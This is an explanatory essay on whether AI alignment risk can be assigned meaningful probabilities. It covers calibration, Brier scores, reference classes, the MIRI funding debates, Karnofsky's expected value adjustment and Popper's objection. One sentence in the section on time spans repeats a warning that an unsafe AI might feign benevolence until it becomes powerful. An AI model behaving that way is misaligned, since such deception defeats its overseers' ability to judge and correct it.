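# Can the AI alignment problem be treated with probability estimates, given its long time horizon?

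## The question and what a probability means here

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their makers, or humanity as a whole, intend. Researchers worry most about systems more capable than humans. Such a system with the wrong goals could be very hard to correct, and in the worst case it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Many researchers estimate the probability that someone will solve the problem in time, or the probability of a catastrophe (informally "p(doom)", with definitions and deadlines that vary from person to person).

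These numbers take the same form as a weather forecaster's chance of rain, but the forecaster has thousands of past days to learn from and finds out the next day whether it rained. Superhuman AI has never arrived before, and the outcome may not be known for decades. The question is whether a percentage can mean anything under those conditions.

### Friendly AI and the expectation of slow work

The older name for the goal was "friendly AI". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly" for a benevolent artificial mind and tried to describe the design that would produce one. The work came from the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gave a tighter definition, AI whose benevolent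 motivations stay stable while the system improves itself. Stability was the hard part because an AI that rewrites its own code might make a million successive changes, and its goals would have to remain intact through all of them.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, wrote in *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* that the name sounded whimsical for a serious research programme and might make people think of C-3PO, the Star Wars robot. One reader, who talked to parts of the British government about AI risk, replied that he could never use the term there without undermining his own points. By the end of 2014 MIRI was writing "aligned" instead. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, applied the word to a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

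That wording still combines two tasks. The forum essay *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* separates them into "aimability", getting an AI to do what its maker or user intends whether or not that is good, and "goalcraft", choosing goals that lead to good outcomes. Someone who gives a 70% chance that alignment gets solved and someone who gives 30% may not disagree if the first means only aimability and the second means both.

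Early writers expected the work to take decades, partly because human-level AI seemed far away but mainly because they thought the theory was missing too. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded in 2010 that nobody knew how to build human-level AI and that they could not have much confidence in its arriving within a few decades, though they thought it unwise to rule out. Soares and Fallenstein compared the missing theory to the early history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, since no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player in terms of trees of possible moves and backtracking through them, a concept that, on their account, Poe had lacked. Soares and Fallenstein saw their own task as doing the same for general intelligence before anyone built the system. Muehlhauser spoke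 of giving the problem "a solid try for a few decades". MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* went further and allowed that alignment might turn out to be many times harder than AI itself.

### Three spans of time

The phrase "long time horizon" runs together three different lengths of time:

- *Time to the event*: how long until the forecast event happens, if it does.
- *Research time*: how long it takes to solve the alignment problem well enough.
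- *Time to resolution*: how long until someone can mark the forecast right or wrong.

Whether alignment is solved in time depends on the difference between how long the research takes and how long it takes for superhuman AI to arrive, so we can infer little about safety from a forecast of either one alone. If AI is 30 years away and alignment needs 50 years of work, the solution comes 20 years late, but if AI is only five years away and alignment needs three, the solution is ready. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), one writer feared that the world's elites might ignore the problem until AI was "only a few decades away", too late to work out the mathematics comfortably.

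Research time also depends on how many people do the research. In a reply to the forum question *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a commenter argued that if a small group could solve the problems over a few decades, a large part of the AI community could probably do it in a fraction of the time, and that such a mobilisation becomes more likely as AI comes visibly closer. If so, a late start does less harm than the number of years left would suggest. But mobilisation helps only with work that more researchers can speed up, which may not include finding a missing concept of the Poe-to-Shannon kind.

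Time to resolution poses a different problem. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to an AI catastrophe exactly five years from now. The event is close, but nobody can score the forecast until then, and anyone deciding how to respond has to decide earlier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that if the catastrophe is existential, learning from failure is impossible by definition. People can only score a forecast of human extinction if extinction does not happen, so the lowest probability will always score best, whether or not it was reasonable.

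Some forecasts have no resolution date. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, quote a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, from machines that outdo people at every task. The question was about the effect on humanity "over the long run", so even a century of good results would not settle the forecast.

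Research time and time to resolution can also differ. A team might finish a correct solution in 2035 but be unable to show that it is correct until a far more capable system has run on it for years. Good behaviour in the meantime would be weak evidence because, as Yudkowsky and colleagues warned, an unsafe AI might mimic benevolence until it became powerful. Vague wording also delays resolution. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, mentions a *Nature* article arguing that today's best systems already count as artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human ability across most tasks). Ord sets the bar higher, so the event has already happened by the article's standard but not by his.

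Many forecasters have moved their expected arrival dates much closer. Ord says the average forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, fell from about 50 years away to about five within a five-year period. The long time horizon is therefore itself in dispute, and Ord's own 80% range for AI that transforms the world runs from 3 years to 100.

### Frequency and credence

A probability can describe a frequency. When an insurer puts the yearly chance of a house fire at one in a thousand, it means that in a large group of similar houses, about one in a thousand burns each year, and anyone with the records can check this.

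A probability can also express a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim. Bets are one way to give a credence practical content. If Anna has a credence of 70% that a bridge will open on time, then a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it does is worth 70 cents to her. The bridge opens only once, so no frequency is involved. Her credences that it will and will not open on time still have to add up to 100%. If she also had a credence of 50% that it would not, she would pay 1.20 dollars for two tickets, one on each outcome, that together pay exactly 1 dollar, and she would be certain to lose 20 cents.

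Estimates of whether alignment will succeed are credences, or degrees of belief, because there is no population of past worlds in which to count successes. This does not make them arbitrary, since credences should be coherent, meaning that they follow the rules of probability. Coherence protects a person from accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose, but a coherent person can still believe absurd things, so an estimate also needs some basis in fact.

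### Calibration and the Brier score

A large set of forecasts can be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated at 10% if about one in ten of the events they rated at 10% occurred. Calibration is a property of the whole set, so no single outcome can establish it.

The Brier score grades forecasts one at a time and then averages them. Code the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the forecast, and square the difference. Lower is better. For a forecast of 70%:

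- If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and also rewards honesty. Someone who believes the probability is 70% and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same person announces 90%, the expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for announcing 50%.

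Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. A better forecaster says 60% on 40 of the days, 24 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of which are wet. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.15, where lower is better. The improvement comes from distinguishing wet days from dry ones, and that ability is most of what makes a probability informative.

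According to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* on the If Anyone Builds It website, superforecasters (generalists with top records on short-range geopolitical questions) gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025, which gives the forecast a score of (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, close to the worst possible. But events rated at 2.3% should happen about one time in 43, so it would take a run of such misses, not just one, to prove the forecasters miscalibrated.

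Forecasts of existential catastrophe can't be checked against a series of similar cases. Suppose one person gives it a 1% chance by some date and another gives it 10%, and the date passes safely. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, so the first person did better. But the first had given the safe outcome a 99% chance and the second 90%, a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. An observer who thought both equally credible beforehand should still think them almost equally credible.

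### Reference classes

When an event has no track record of its own, forecasters choose a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. Critch and Krueger give a small example using human extinction from natural causes, which has not happened in the past 100 centuries. They use Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating a chance from a short record. After *s* occurrences in *n* trials, the estimated probability of another occurrence in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With *s* = 0 and *n* = 100, the probability of extinction in the next century is 1/102, or just under 1%. Critch and Krueger call this application "naive" and treat the result as an upper limit.

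The answer depends heavily on where the record starts. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 3,000 centuries, and applying the same rule to that record gives about 0.03%, some thirty times less. Both calculations are correct, but in this case the longer record is clearly better, since there is no reason to discard 2,900 centuries of survival.

Choosing a reference class is much harder for AI. An analyst could class superhuman AI with new technologies, none of which has yet caused human extinction, or with arrivals of a more capable competitor, which have harmed many animals. Each class resembles superhuman AI in some way but leaves out something that may matter more. Critch and Krueger do not extend the record of natural risks to human-made ones. They think that if humans go extinct within a century, human activity is by far the more likely cause.

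### From a probability to a decision

People want these numbers largely to help them decide things such as whether to fund alignment research or slow AI development down. The standard tool is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a research programme lowers the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, and eight billion people are alive, the expected gain is 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million lives. If the true reduction is a hundred times smaller, the expected gain is 80,000 lives. The multiplication is easy, but any error in the estimated reduction changes the result by the same factor.

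Early advocates often made this kind of argument without figures. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that early work might prove irrelevant, but argued that making no preparations carried much larger risks. Their argument holds only if early work has some real chance of helping. Muehlhauser himself asked a researcher to develop the opposing case, and *Can we know what to do about AI?* states it: even if AI is somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of the century, how could anyone know what to do about it so far in advance?

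Do probability estimates about alignment separate likelier outcomes from less likely ones better than a guess would, and should anyone act on them? The answers to these two questions can differ. A sound estimate of 10% is of little use to someone who knows of no action that would change the probability. A very rough estimate may be enough if the same cheap precaution makes sense at any probability from 1% to 50%.

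## The dispute over whether friendly AI research could succeed, 2010 to 2014

In 2010 the Singularity Institute was asking donors to pay for friendly AI research, arguing that few other gifts could do as much good. This would be true only if superhuman AI arrived, it was dangerous without a safeguard, a small group found that safeguard, and the AI's builders used the safeguard. Critics began to ask what probability the institute gave to each step. Much of the argument took place on Less Wrong, a discussion site founded by Yudkowsky.

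### A request for the calculation

Alexander Kruel, a blogger who followed the institute closely, asked for a concise, mathematical paper explaining how it had come to make friendly AI its top priority, including the probabilities it had used and the reasoning behind each one. He also wanted the paper to address the downsides of slowing AI research, the chance that AI would improve gradually and stay controllable, and the fact that most AI researchers disagreed with the institute. He cited an assessment of asteroid deflection by the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok as a model.

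Kruel objected that outsiders could not reassess the institute's figures without the variables and formulas behind them. He did not object to people stating probabilities and revising them. Michael Anissimov, a futurist writer, had already defended bare numbers on the grounds that people can record, check and update them, whereas "pretty likely" first has to be translated into a number. That is a fair point about vague words, but it doesn't address Kruel's objection. Suppose two people both give 20% to an AI catastrophe. The first multiplied a 40% chance that superhuman AI arrives this century by a 50% chance that it then turns out badly, and the second relied on intuition. If new evidence halves the chance of arrival, the first estimate drops to 10% and everyone can see why, but nobody can tell how the second estimate should change.

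Yudkowsky had explained why he was wary of this sort of exercise in a 2008 essay, "When (Not) To Use Probabilities". He accepted the laws of probability but doubted that people get closer to obeying them by attaching a number to a vague feeling, putting the number through a formula and trusting the result over the feeling. He thought numbers should come from a numerical procedure, such as counting cases. But he allowed that naming a figure can expose an inconsistency, such as rating a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts.

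He still used rough figures when he needed them to make a decision. During an online argument involving the novelist Greg Egan, he said the odds that badly made AI would wipe out humanity were easily more than 10%. He added that if anyone could show the odds were under 1%, even by a qualitative argument, he would set AI aside until more realistic dangers had been dealt with. Judging whether a risk is above or below 1% takes far less precision than Kruel was asking for, but it still requires a reason, which Kruel also wanted to see.

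### One in a billion

In 2010, Jonah Sinick, a Less Wrong contributor with a background in pure mathematics, estimated that Yudkowsky had less than a one in a billion chance of playing a critical role in a successful friendly AI project.

One critic tried to show that Sinick's upper limit of one in a billion was the wrong order of magnitude by splitting the probability into two factors. The first was the chance that human-level AI arrives in the not-too-distant future, which the critic put at 80% but set at only 1% for the argument. The second was the chance that Yudkowsky would be among ten people playing critical roles, if they were drawn at random from everyone who might plausibly do the work. For the result to be as low as one in a billion, there would have to be 100 million candidates as well qualified as Yudkowsky. The critic counted about 3.3 million people in all computing and mathematical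 occupations, of whom perhaps one in a hundred had heard of friendly AI. With those 33,000 as the candidates, the probability is about three in a million, some 3,000 times Sinick's limit.

Sinick replied that the draw would not be random. He said that researchers' productivity in pure mathematics varies by many orders of magnitude, and he doubted that the institute's staff were near the top. He also pointed out that the calculation assumed friendly AI would come before unfriendly AI. Both are good objections to the critic's figure, but neither justifies returning to an estimate of one in a billion.

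Another participant tried to justify a figure as small as Sinick's by multiplying probabilities. If success needs nine separate things to go right, each with a one in ten chance, the product is one in a billion, and nine such hurdles seemed plausible. The reply was that the argument needs far more than plausibility. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the nine hurdles exist, and thinks the chance of success without them would be one in a thousand. The overall probability is then at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher than one in a billion. A figure as small as Sinick's is therefore reasonable only for someone almost certain about the structure of the problem, and nobody in 2010 had grounds for that certainty. Near-certainty of success would have needed the same kind of grounds.

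A low chance that one person will solve the problem also leaves open whether it can be solved at all. In the comments on Sinick's essay *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), one reader wondered whether Sinick's estimate meant that the world needed a billion researchers of Yudkowsky's ability. Another replied that he would probably fail to move a couch downstairs alone but would probably manage with a friend.

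In the essay itself, Sinick argued instead that nobody can have good reason to believe they are the most important person in history before they have visibly changed humanity's fate. He suspected Yudkowsky of believing this about himself, though a later edit softened the charge. Yudkowsky replied that to learn about friendly AI, one has to reason about friendly AI. If a neglected problem really were critical, he argued, Sinick's rule would forbid the first person who noticed from believing it was critical, and one could then "prove" from psychology alone that the problem did not matter.

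The rule therefore fails as an absolute. A reader then restated it in terms of reference classes, and that version still holds. If only one in 10,000 people who hold such a belief about themselves turns out to be right, an observer should start from that probability and ask whether the facts about AI are strong enough to overcome it, which they might be. In 2014 Sinick wrote in a note added to *The Importance of Self-Doubt* that his criticisms no longer applied to MIRI, as the institute was by then called.

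### Karnofsky's adjustment

Some supporters of work on extinction risk argued that if the survival of humanity is worth enough, any imaginable chance of securing it beats an ordinary charity. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, replied to this argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

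He began with restaurant reviews. One restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more, although its average is lower. To account for this, BeerAdvocate, a beer-ranking site, in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. Applying the same rule to the restaurants lowers the first to about 3.97 and the second only to about 4.70.

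Karnofsky wanted donors to treat estimates of a charity's value in the same way. They start with a prior, which is what they would expect of a project before seeing the estimate, and then combine the two. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the case in which both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The adjusted value is the average of prior and estimate, each weighted by one over its variance, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation:

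adjusted value = (prior ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the two get equal weight and the adjusted value is 5. If the error's standard deviation is 10, the estimate gets 1/100 of the prior's weight, so the adjusted value is 0.1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.1.

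| Standard deviation of the error | Share of the weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

The estimate needs this correction even if it is unbiased (as likely to be too low as too high), because a donor who picks the most impressive of many rough estimates will tend to pick one that came out too high by luck.

A distant payoff makes the error in an estimate larger, partly because there are more steps to guess. A donor to a charity that hands out mosquito nets needs to know what the nets cost and how many deaths they prevent. A donor to friendly AI research in 2011 had to guess when AI would arrive, whether the theory would fit whatever design people eventually built, whether the builders would use it, and how much difference it would then make. Some of those steps depended on ideas nobody had yet had, which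 Karl Popper argued nobody can predict. If five independent factors are each uncertain by a factor of 3, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 12, and with ten factors it is about 32. These are one-standard-deviation ranges, so the truth will often lie outside them. The net charity can also count deaths after a few years and correct its figures, but a research group whose result matters in 2040 can't.

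Even short-range estimates can go badly wrong. In a follow-up, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, GiveWell reported major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness figures for foreign aid, where outcomes are at least measurable.

### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky also applied the formula to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginably large number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty, but however small a probability the victim gives it, the stranger can name a number of people large enough for the expected harm to outweigh five dollars.

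A victim who assumes that the claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless still values it at 0.0001*X*, where *X* is the claimed value, and this grows without limit as *X* grows. Karnofsky instead supposed that the error in such a claim is about as large as the claim itself. With the same prior as before, the adjusted value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1), which shrinks as *X* grows, so a more extravagant threat gives the victim less reason to pay. For a claim of a million, the first method gives 100 and Karnofsky's gives about one millionth.

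*Error adjusted expected value* (2011), by a philosophy blogger, applied the idea to guesses that a frightening future technology would destroy the world. On this view, such a guess should barely move anyone from their prior, while a well-established asteroid risk of the same size should count almost in full.

Yudkowsky took a different approach to the puzzle in "Pascal's Muggle" (2013), where he examined a suggestion by Robin Hanson. Hanson proposed that because very few people can decide the fate of *N* others, a claim to have that power should start with a probability of roughly 1/*N*. The expected number of lives at stake is then about one, however large *N* is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. But under this rule, someone who started at a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰ shouldn't believe the mugger even if he tears a hole in the sky to prove his powers, because human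 senses aren't reliable enough to overcome such low odds. The "muggle" of the title is the person who remains unmoved by such evidence. Yudkowsky thought a good rule should protect people from muggers without making them ignore evidence.

### Replies to Karnofsky

Toby Ord agreed in the comments at GiveWell that estimates need adjusting towards a prior, just as someone who scores 150 on an IQ test should expect a lower score the second time. But he thought Karnofsky had mixed up two questions, whether to choose the option with the highest expected value and how to calculate that value. Only the second was in dispute. Ord also rejected the normal distribution for cases such as the mugging.

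The choice of prior distribution matters a great deal. Under a normal prior, a project ten standard deviations better than average has a probability below one in 10²³, so hardly any evidence could convince someone that a project is that good. If the prior instead assumes that one project in a thousand is that good, evidence a thousand times more likely to come from such a project than from an ordinary one brings the odds to about even.

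Karnofsky had said that his analysis also works on logarithms, which suit quantities that range over many orders of magnitude, but the mugging then comes out differently. Suppose ordinary projects have a value of about 1, give or take a factor of 10, and someone claims a value of a million, give or take a factor of 1,000. The adjusted median is about 4. For a claim of a trillion with the same error, it is about 16. A bigger claim now gets a bigger adjusted value, unless its error grows fast enough to cancel the gain, so a claim is no longer undermined just by being extravagant. The general advice to discount shaky estimates holds under either assumption.

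The prior is just as hard to settle. David Barry, another commenter, assumed that a figure of 100 dollars per life saved described a charity in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the typical charity in his model saves a life for about 4,500 dollars. If they differ only by a factor of 10, it saves one for about 260 dollars. (He later noticed that he had left out the adjustment to the 100 dollars itself.) Nobody had measured the spread, so two donors who differed only in the spread they assumed could disagree seventeenfold. Karnofsky admitted that he could not write down his own prior. He trusted his intuition more than a formula that left out most of what he knew.

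Amodei went further, saying that the formula was meant to show how misleading a raw estimate can be, and that using it for precise calculation would be much harder. He thought expected value might be the wrong level at which to analyze such choices, just as simulating every particle on Earth would be the wrong way to explain the Second World War. If people understood a future danger well enough to counter it, acting would be a good bet whatever the detailed calculations showed. Until then, a detailed model would not teach them much. A commenter, Jonah S., replied that projects probably differ in value by many orders of magnitude and that unaided intuition often misses differences that large. He wanted to use both methods together.

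People may also apply the correction twice. Karnofsky's formula takes in a raw, noisy estimate. A considered credence of 10% should already include the person's prior, so anyone who shrinks it again counts the prior twice. Whether a published figure for AI risk is a raw estimate or a finished credence depends on how its author arrived at it, which Kruel had wanted to know.

### A "medium" probability

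Yudkowsky's simpler answer to the comparison with Pascal's mugging was that the probabilities were not small. He told colleagues never to answer "AI risks are small" by saying that a small probability is still worth addressing. He said that he was usually willing to ignore a one-time risk of 0.1% when planning, but that 10% was much too high to ignore.

A donor needs to know the chance that the research will reduce the danger, as well as how large the danger is. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a reader asked what the institute's figure was based on and what it counted as success. Yudkowsky replied that hardly anyone else was working on the problem. He wrote that it is hard to add much to a rope that many people are pulling, "but this is not a well-tugged rope!" He would expect funding to bring progress on an ordinary mathematical problem, and he saw no reason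 why an important one should be harder.

The reader objected that progress is not the same as success. A team that has solved 80% of the problem when somebody else builds an unfriendly AI has saved nobody. Neglect is a good reason to think that one more researcher will make a difference, but it doesn't indicate how much work remains for the whole field.

Success also meant several things in the discussion. For Yudkowsky, the most obvious success was building a friendly AI, though he would also have been content if others picked up MIRI's work and history recorded that it had mattered. But in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said he had never had much hope of handing safety results to "a random AGI project 30 years from now", because the builders would need to have taken the danger seriously from the start.

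The sceptical reader put the chance that MIRI would prove to have been valuable, *if* humanity reached a good future, at more than 10% and maybe 50%. Because this is a conditional probability, even the higher figure could imply a small overall chance. If the chance of a good future is only 2%, there is a 1% chance that humanity reaches one and MIRI proves to have been valuable.

Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI, disagreed with both halves of this picture. He considered catastrophe less certain, partly because AI developers would attend to control once they saw powerful AI coming, and he considered MIRI less likely to be decisive. He thought MIRI had reduced the risk by less than ten percentage points. He also argued that MIRI didn't need a "medium" chance to deserve support. World output was then about 80 trillion dollars a year, and governments had spent more than 100 million dollars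 on asteroids, although the yearly risk of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs was around one in 100 million. On Shulman's figures, multiplying even one year of output by a one-in-10,000 reduction in risk gives 8 billion dollars.

Multiplying like this only works if the research does no harm. Wei Dai, another participant in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, thought that some of MIRI's mathematics might bring dangerous AI closer. If so, a small chance of making things worse could outweigh a small chance of success, and a donor would have to estimate the difference between two uncertain probabilities. Yudkowsky found a net harm implausible, but Wei Dai replied that every AI researcher thinks the same of their own work.

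When pressed for his own estimate, Yudkowsky said that he did not know how to make one. He argued that people sometimes do things that look impossible, and that a critic using reference classes would also have ruled out Google, Apple and his own Harry Potter fan fiction, which he had used to recruit mathematical talent. Shulman answered that reference classes need not be so crude. Ability, past achievement and the judgement of good investors can all raise the estimate for a particular founder, and he had rated Mark Zuckerberg's prospects very highly before Facebook existed. He also listed projects of Yudkowsky's that had achieved little, including an attempt to build AI before a nanotechnology war that Yudkowsky had expected by 2015. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes the forecast, in which he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving and expected self-improving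 AI around 2020. The war did not happen, and although one failed forecast does not refute his later arguments, it is a reason to want more support for them than his confidence.

### The size of the number and the need for one

Yudkowsky also denied that donors needed an absolute probability, since they could compare projects by how plausibly each one would lead to a good outcome. This is right for donors who have already decided to work on AI risk. A project that improves the odds twice as much per dollar as another is the better choice whether the odds started at 1% or at 40%. But many of MIRI's potential donors were choosing between AI research and malaria nets, and they needed to know the absolute probability at least to within an order of magnitude or two. Yudkowsky's own promise to drop AI if the risk fell below 1% also depended on an absolute probability.

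So he objected to invented precision, and a rough bound is still a number. Sinick, Shulman and the critic with the 33,000 candidates were arguing about how large the number was. The extreme low estimate, one in a billion, was the least defensible because it required a certainty about the problem that nobody had. "Medium" was never defined well enough to test. Kruel's complaint applied to any figure given without reasons.

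Karnofsky's adjustment requires a prior, an estimate and the size of the estimate's error, whereas the simple calculation requires only the estimate, so he was not arguing against the use of numbers. He showed that a large estimate of the good that research might do is weak evidence when its error is also large. That was a reason to discount the case for funding MIRI in 2011, by an amount that depended on priors nobody could agree on, but it did not change the probability of an AI catastrophe.

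## Arguments over whether distant, unprecedented events have usable probabilities

Karnofsky treated estimates about AI as noisy and wanted donors to shrink them towards a prior. Other critics argue that an event as distant and unfamiliar as an AI catastrophe has no probability that anyone could estimate, or at least none that anyone should act on.

### Knight and Keynes on unmeasurable uncertainty

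In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk," which people can measure, from "uncertainty," which they can't. In one of his examples, a champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, so he can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer launching a new product, however, has no large group of similar launches to count.

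In 1937 John Maynard Keynes listed things whose probability he thought nobody could calculate, including the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He had already argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that some probabilities have no number, and that people can't even rank some of them against each other.

Applied to AI, the objection goes like this:

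1. People can measure a probability only by counting equally likely cases, as with dice, or by counting how often something happens in a group of similar cases.
2. An AI catastrophe allows neither kind of counting.
3. So nobody can measure its probability.
4. Nobody should base a decision on a probability that nobody can measure.

The first two statements are roughly true, and the third follows from them. The fourth is a separate claim, and neither Knight's nor Keynes's account of business supports it. Knight observed that business people form an estimate anyway, judge how far to trust it, and then act. Keynes thought the need to act left them little choice.

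People who say they have no idea how likely something is usually have some idea. Ben, for example, might say this about an AI catastrophe before 2100. If he thinks the catastrophe is more likely than drawing the only red ball from an urn of a billion, his credence is above one in a billion. If he thinks it is less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which 999 of 1,000 balls are red, his credence is below 99.9%. Somewhere between these limits he may be unable to say which is more likely, as Keynes would have expected, and some theorists would describe his state of mind with a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

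The middle of a wide range can still be a bad guess. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking Ed, who knows little about volcanoes, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer 700 times too high. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania can at least rule out ten thousand and twenty billion, but a small probability has no such lower limit, so a guess at one can be wrong by almost any factor.

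### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host a podcast together, base a stronger objection on the work of the philosopher Karl Popper. Their target is longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously, perhaps more than anything else. Longtermists often give AI risk as a reason to act now. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the core of Popper's argument from *The Poverty of Historicism*:

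1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper defends the second premise by arguing that anyone who could say today what scientists will discover in 2040 would already have made the discovery. He credited a more formal version of the proof to a conversation with Alan Turing in about 1950. Building superhuman AI and aligning it may both depend on future discoveries, so the argument seems to apply to both.

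Masrani adds that a person living in 1200 could not have assigned even a low credence to the invention of the internet in the 1990s, because they could not have conceived of it.

Popper's reasoning rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but it doesn't rule out estimating whether the discovery will come. In 1990, a mathematician could ask whether anyone would prove Fermat's Last Theorem by 2000 without knowing any of the proof. Even in 1200, someone could have asked whether a message would ever cross Europe in an hour. They would have had very little evidence for an answer, but estimating one would not have been logically impossible. The example from 1200 is still a warning for AI forecasters, who may be leaving out possibilities that nobody has thought of yet.

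Defenders of Popper's argument use the history of Fermat's theorem against such estimates. On the morning of 19 September 1994, Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on fixing a gap in his first proof, but he found the repair that day. Nobody was better placed to judge his chances, and he would probably have rated them very low. But one surprise can't show that such estimates are worthless. If one in twenty mathematicians in that position succeeds within the day, then 5% was a reasonable estimate for Wiles, even though he succeeded.

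People also do not behave as if all future discoveries were equally unpredictable. Someone offered odds of 100 to 1 on a commercially viable fusion plant operating by 2030, with a choice of which side to take, should be indifferent if they have no view at all. Most people would quickly bet against the plant, and they would seem to have a reason to.

How much a forecaster can know depends on how many of the necessary discoveries people have already made. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a year after the discovery of the neutron, but nobody could have done so in 1833. Knowing about the neutron was not enough for Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, who had just dismissed useful atomic power as moonshine. People forecasting when powerful AI will arrive may now be closer to Szilard's position than to that of someone in 1833, but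 a method for aligning it may still depend on a concept that nobody has.

Popper's conclusion still allowed for predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, the kind a government usually needs. A forecast of what happens if companies train much larger AI systems without better safeguards has this form, although new knowledge could still prove it wrong.

### Trends, infinite futures and missing data

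Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to Masrani that predicting AI differs from predicting climate change only in degree. He argued that climate policy also depends on future technology, yet nobody concludes from this that governments should do nothing. Masrani answered that climate forecasts use physical laws, which always hold, whereas AI forecasts use trends, which stop. Masrani's example was a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two, but won't be fifty feet tall at age fifty.

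Masrani is right that trends aren't guaranteed to continue. But the temperature in 2100 depends on how much carbon people emit as well as on physics, and emissions follow trends. Masrani accepts some extrapolation but objects to extending trends arbitrarily far, so his objection weakens as forecasts of AI's arrival shorten from fifty years to five. It weakens less for forecasts of catastrophe, because there is no existing trend in AI catastrophes to extend.

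Masrani also objects on mathematical grounds that expected values over all possible futures are undefined. Suppose an endless row of balls alternates between black and white, and the black balls represent futures where humanity dies out. Half the balls seem to be black. Because neither colour ever runs out, the same balls can be rearranged so that two black ones come before each white one, and then two-thirds seem to be black. Masrani concludes that the probabilities of these futures have no meaning without some principled way of weighting them.

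Masrani reports in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* that the most common reply to the infinity argument was that it proves too much. Next week can also go in infinitely many ways, and people still forecast its weather. A forecaster can sort all possible futures into two groups, those with an AI catastrophe by 2100 and those without, and give the groups probabilities that add up to 100%. Counting the futures in each group wouldn't give those probabilities, and counting can fail even with finitely many outcomes, since a six-sided die may be loaded. The argument has more force against the expected *number* of future people, which can grow without limit. When applied to the probability of a catastrophe by a given date, it reduces to the objection that there are no data.

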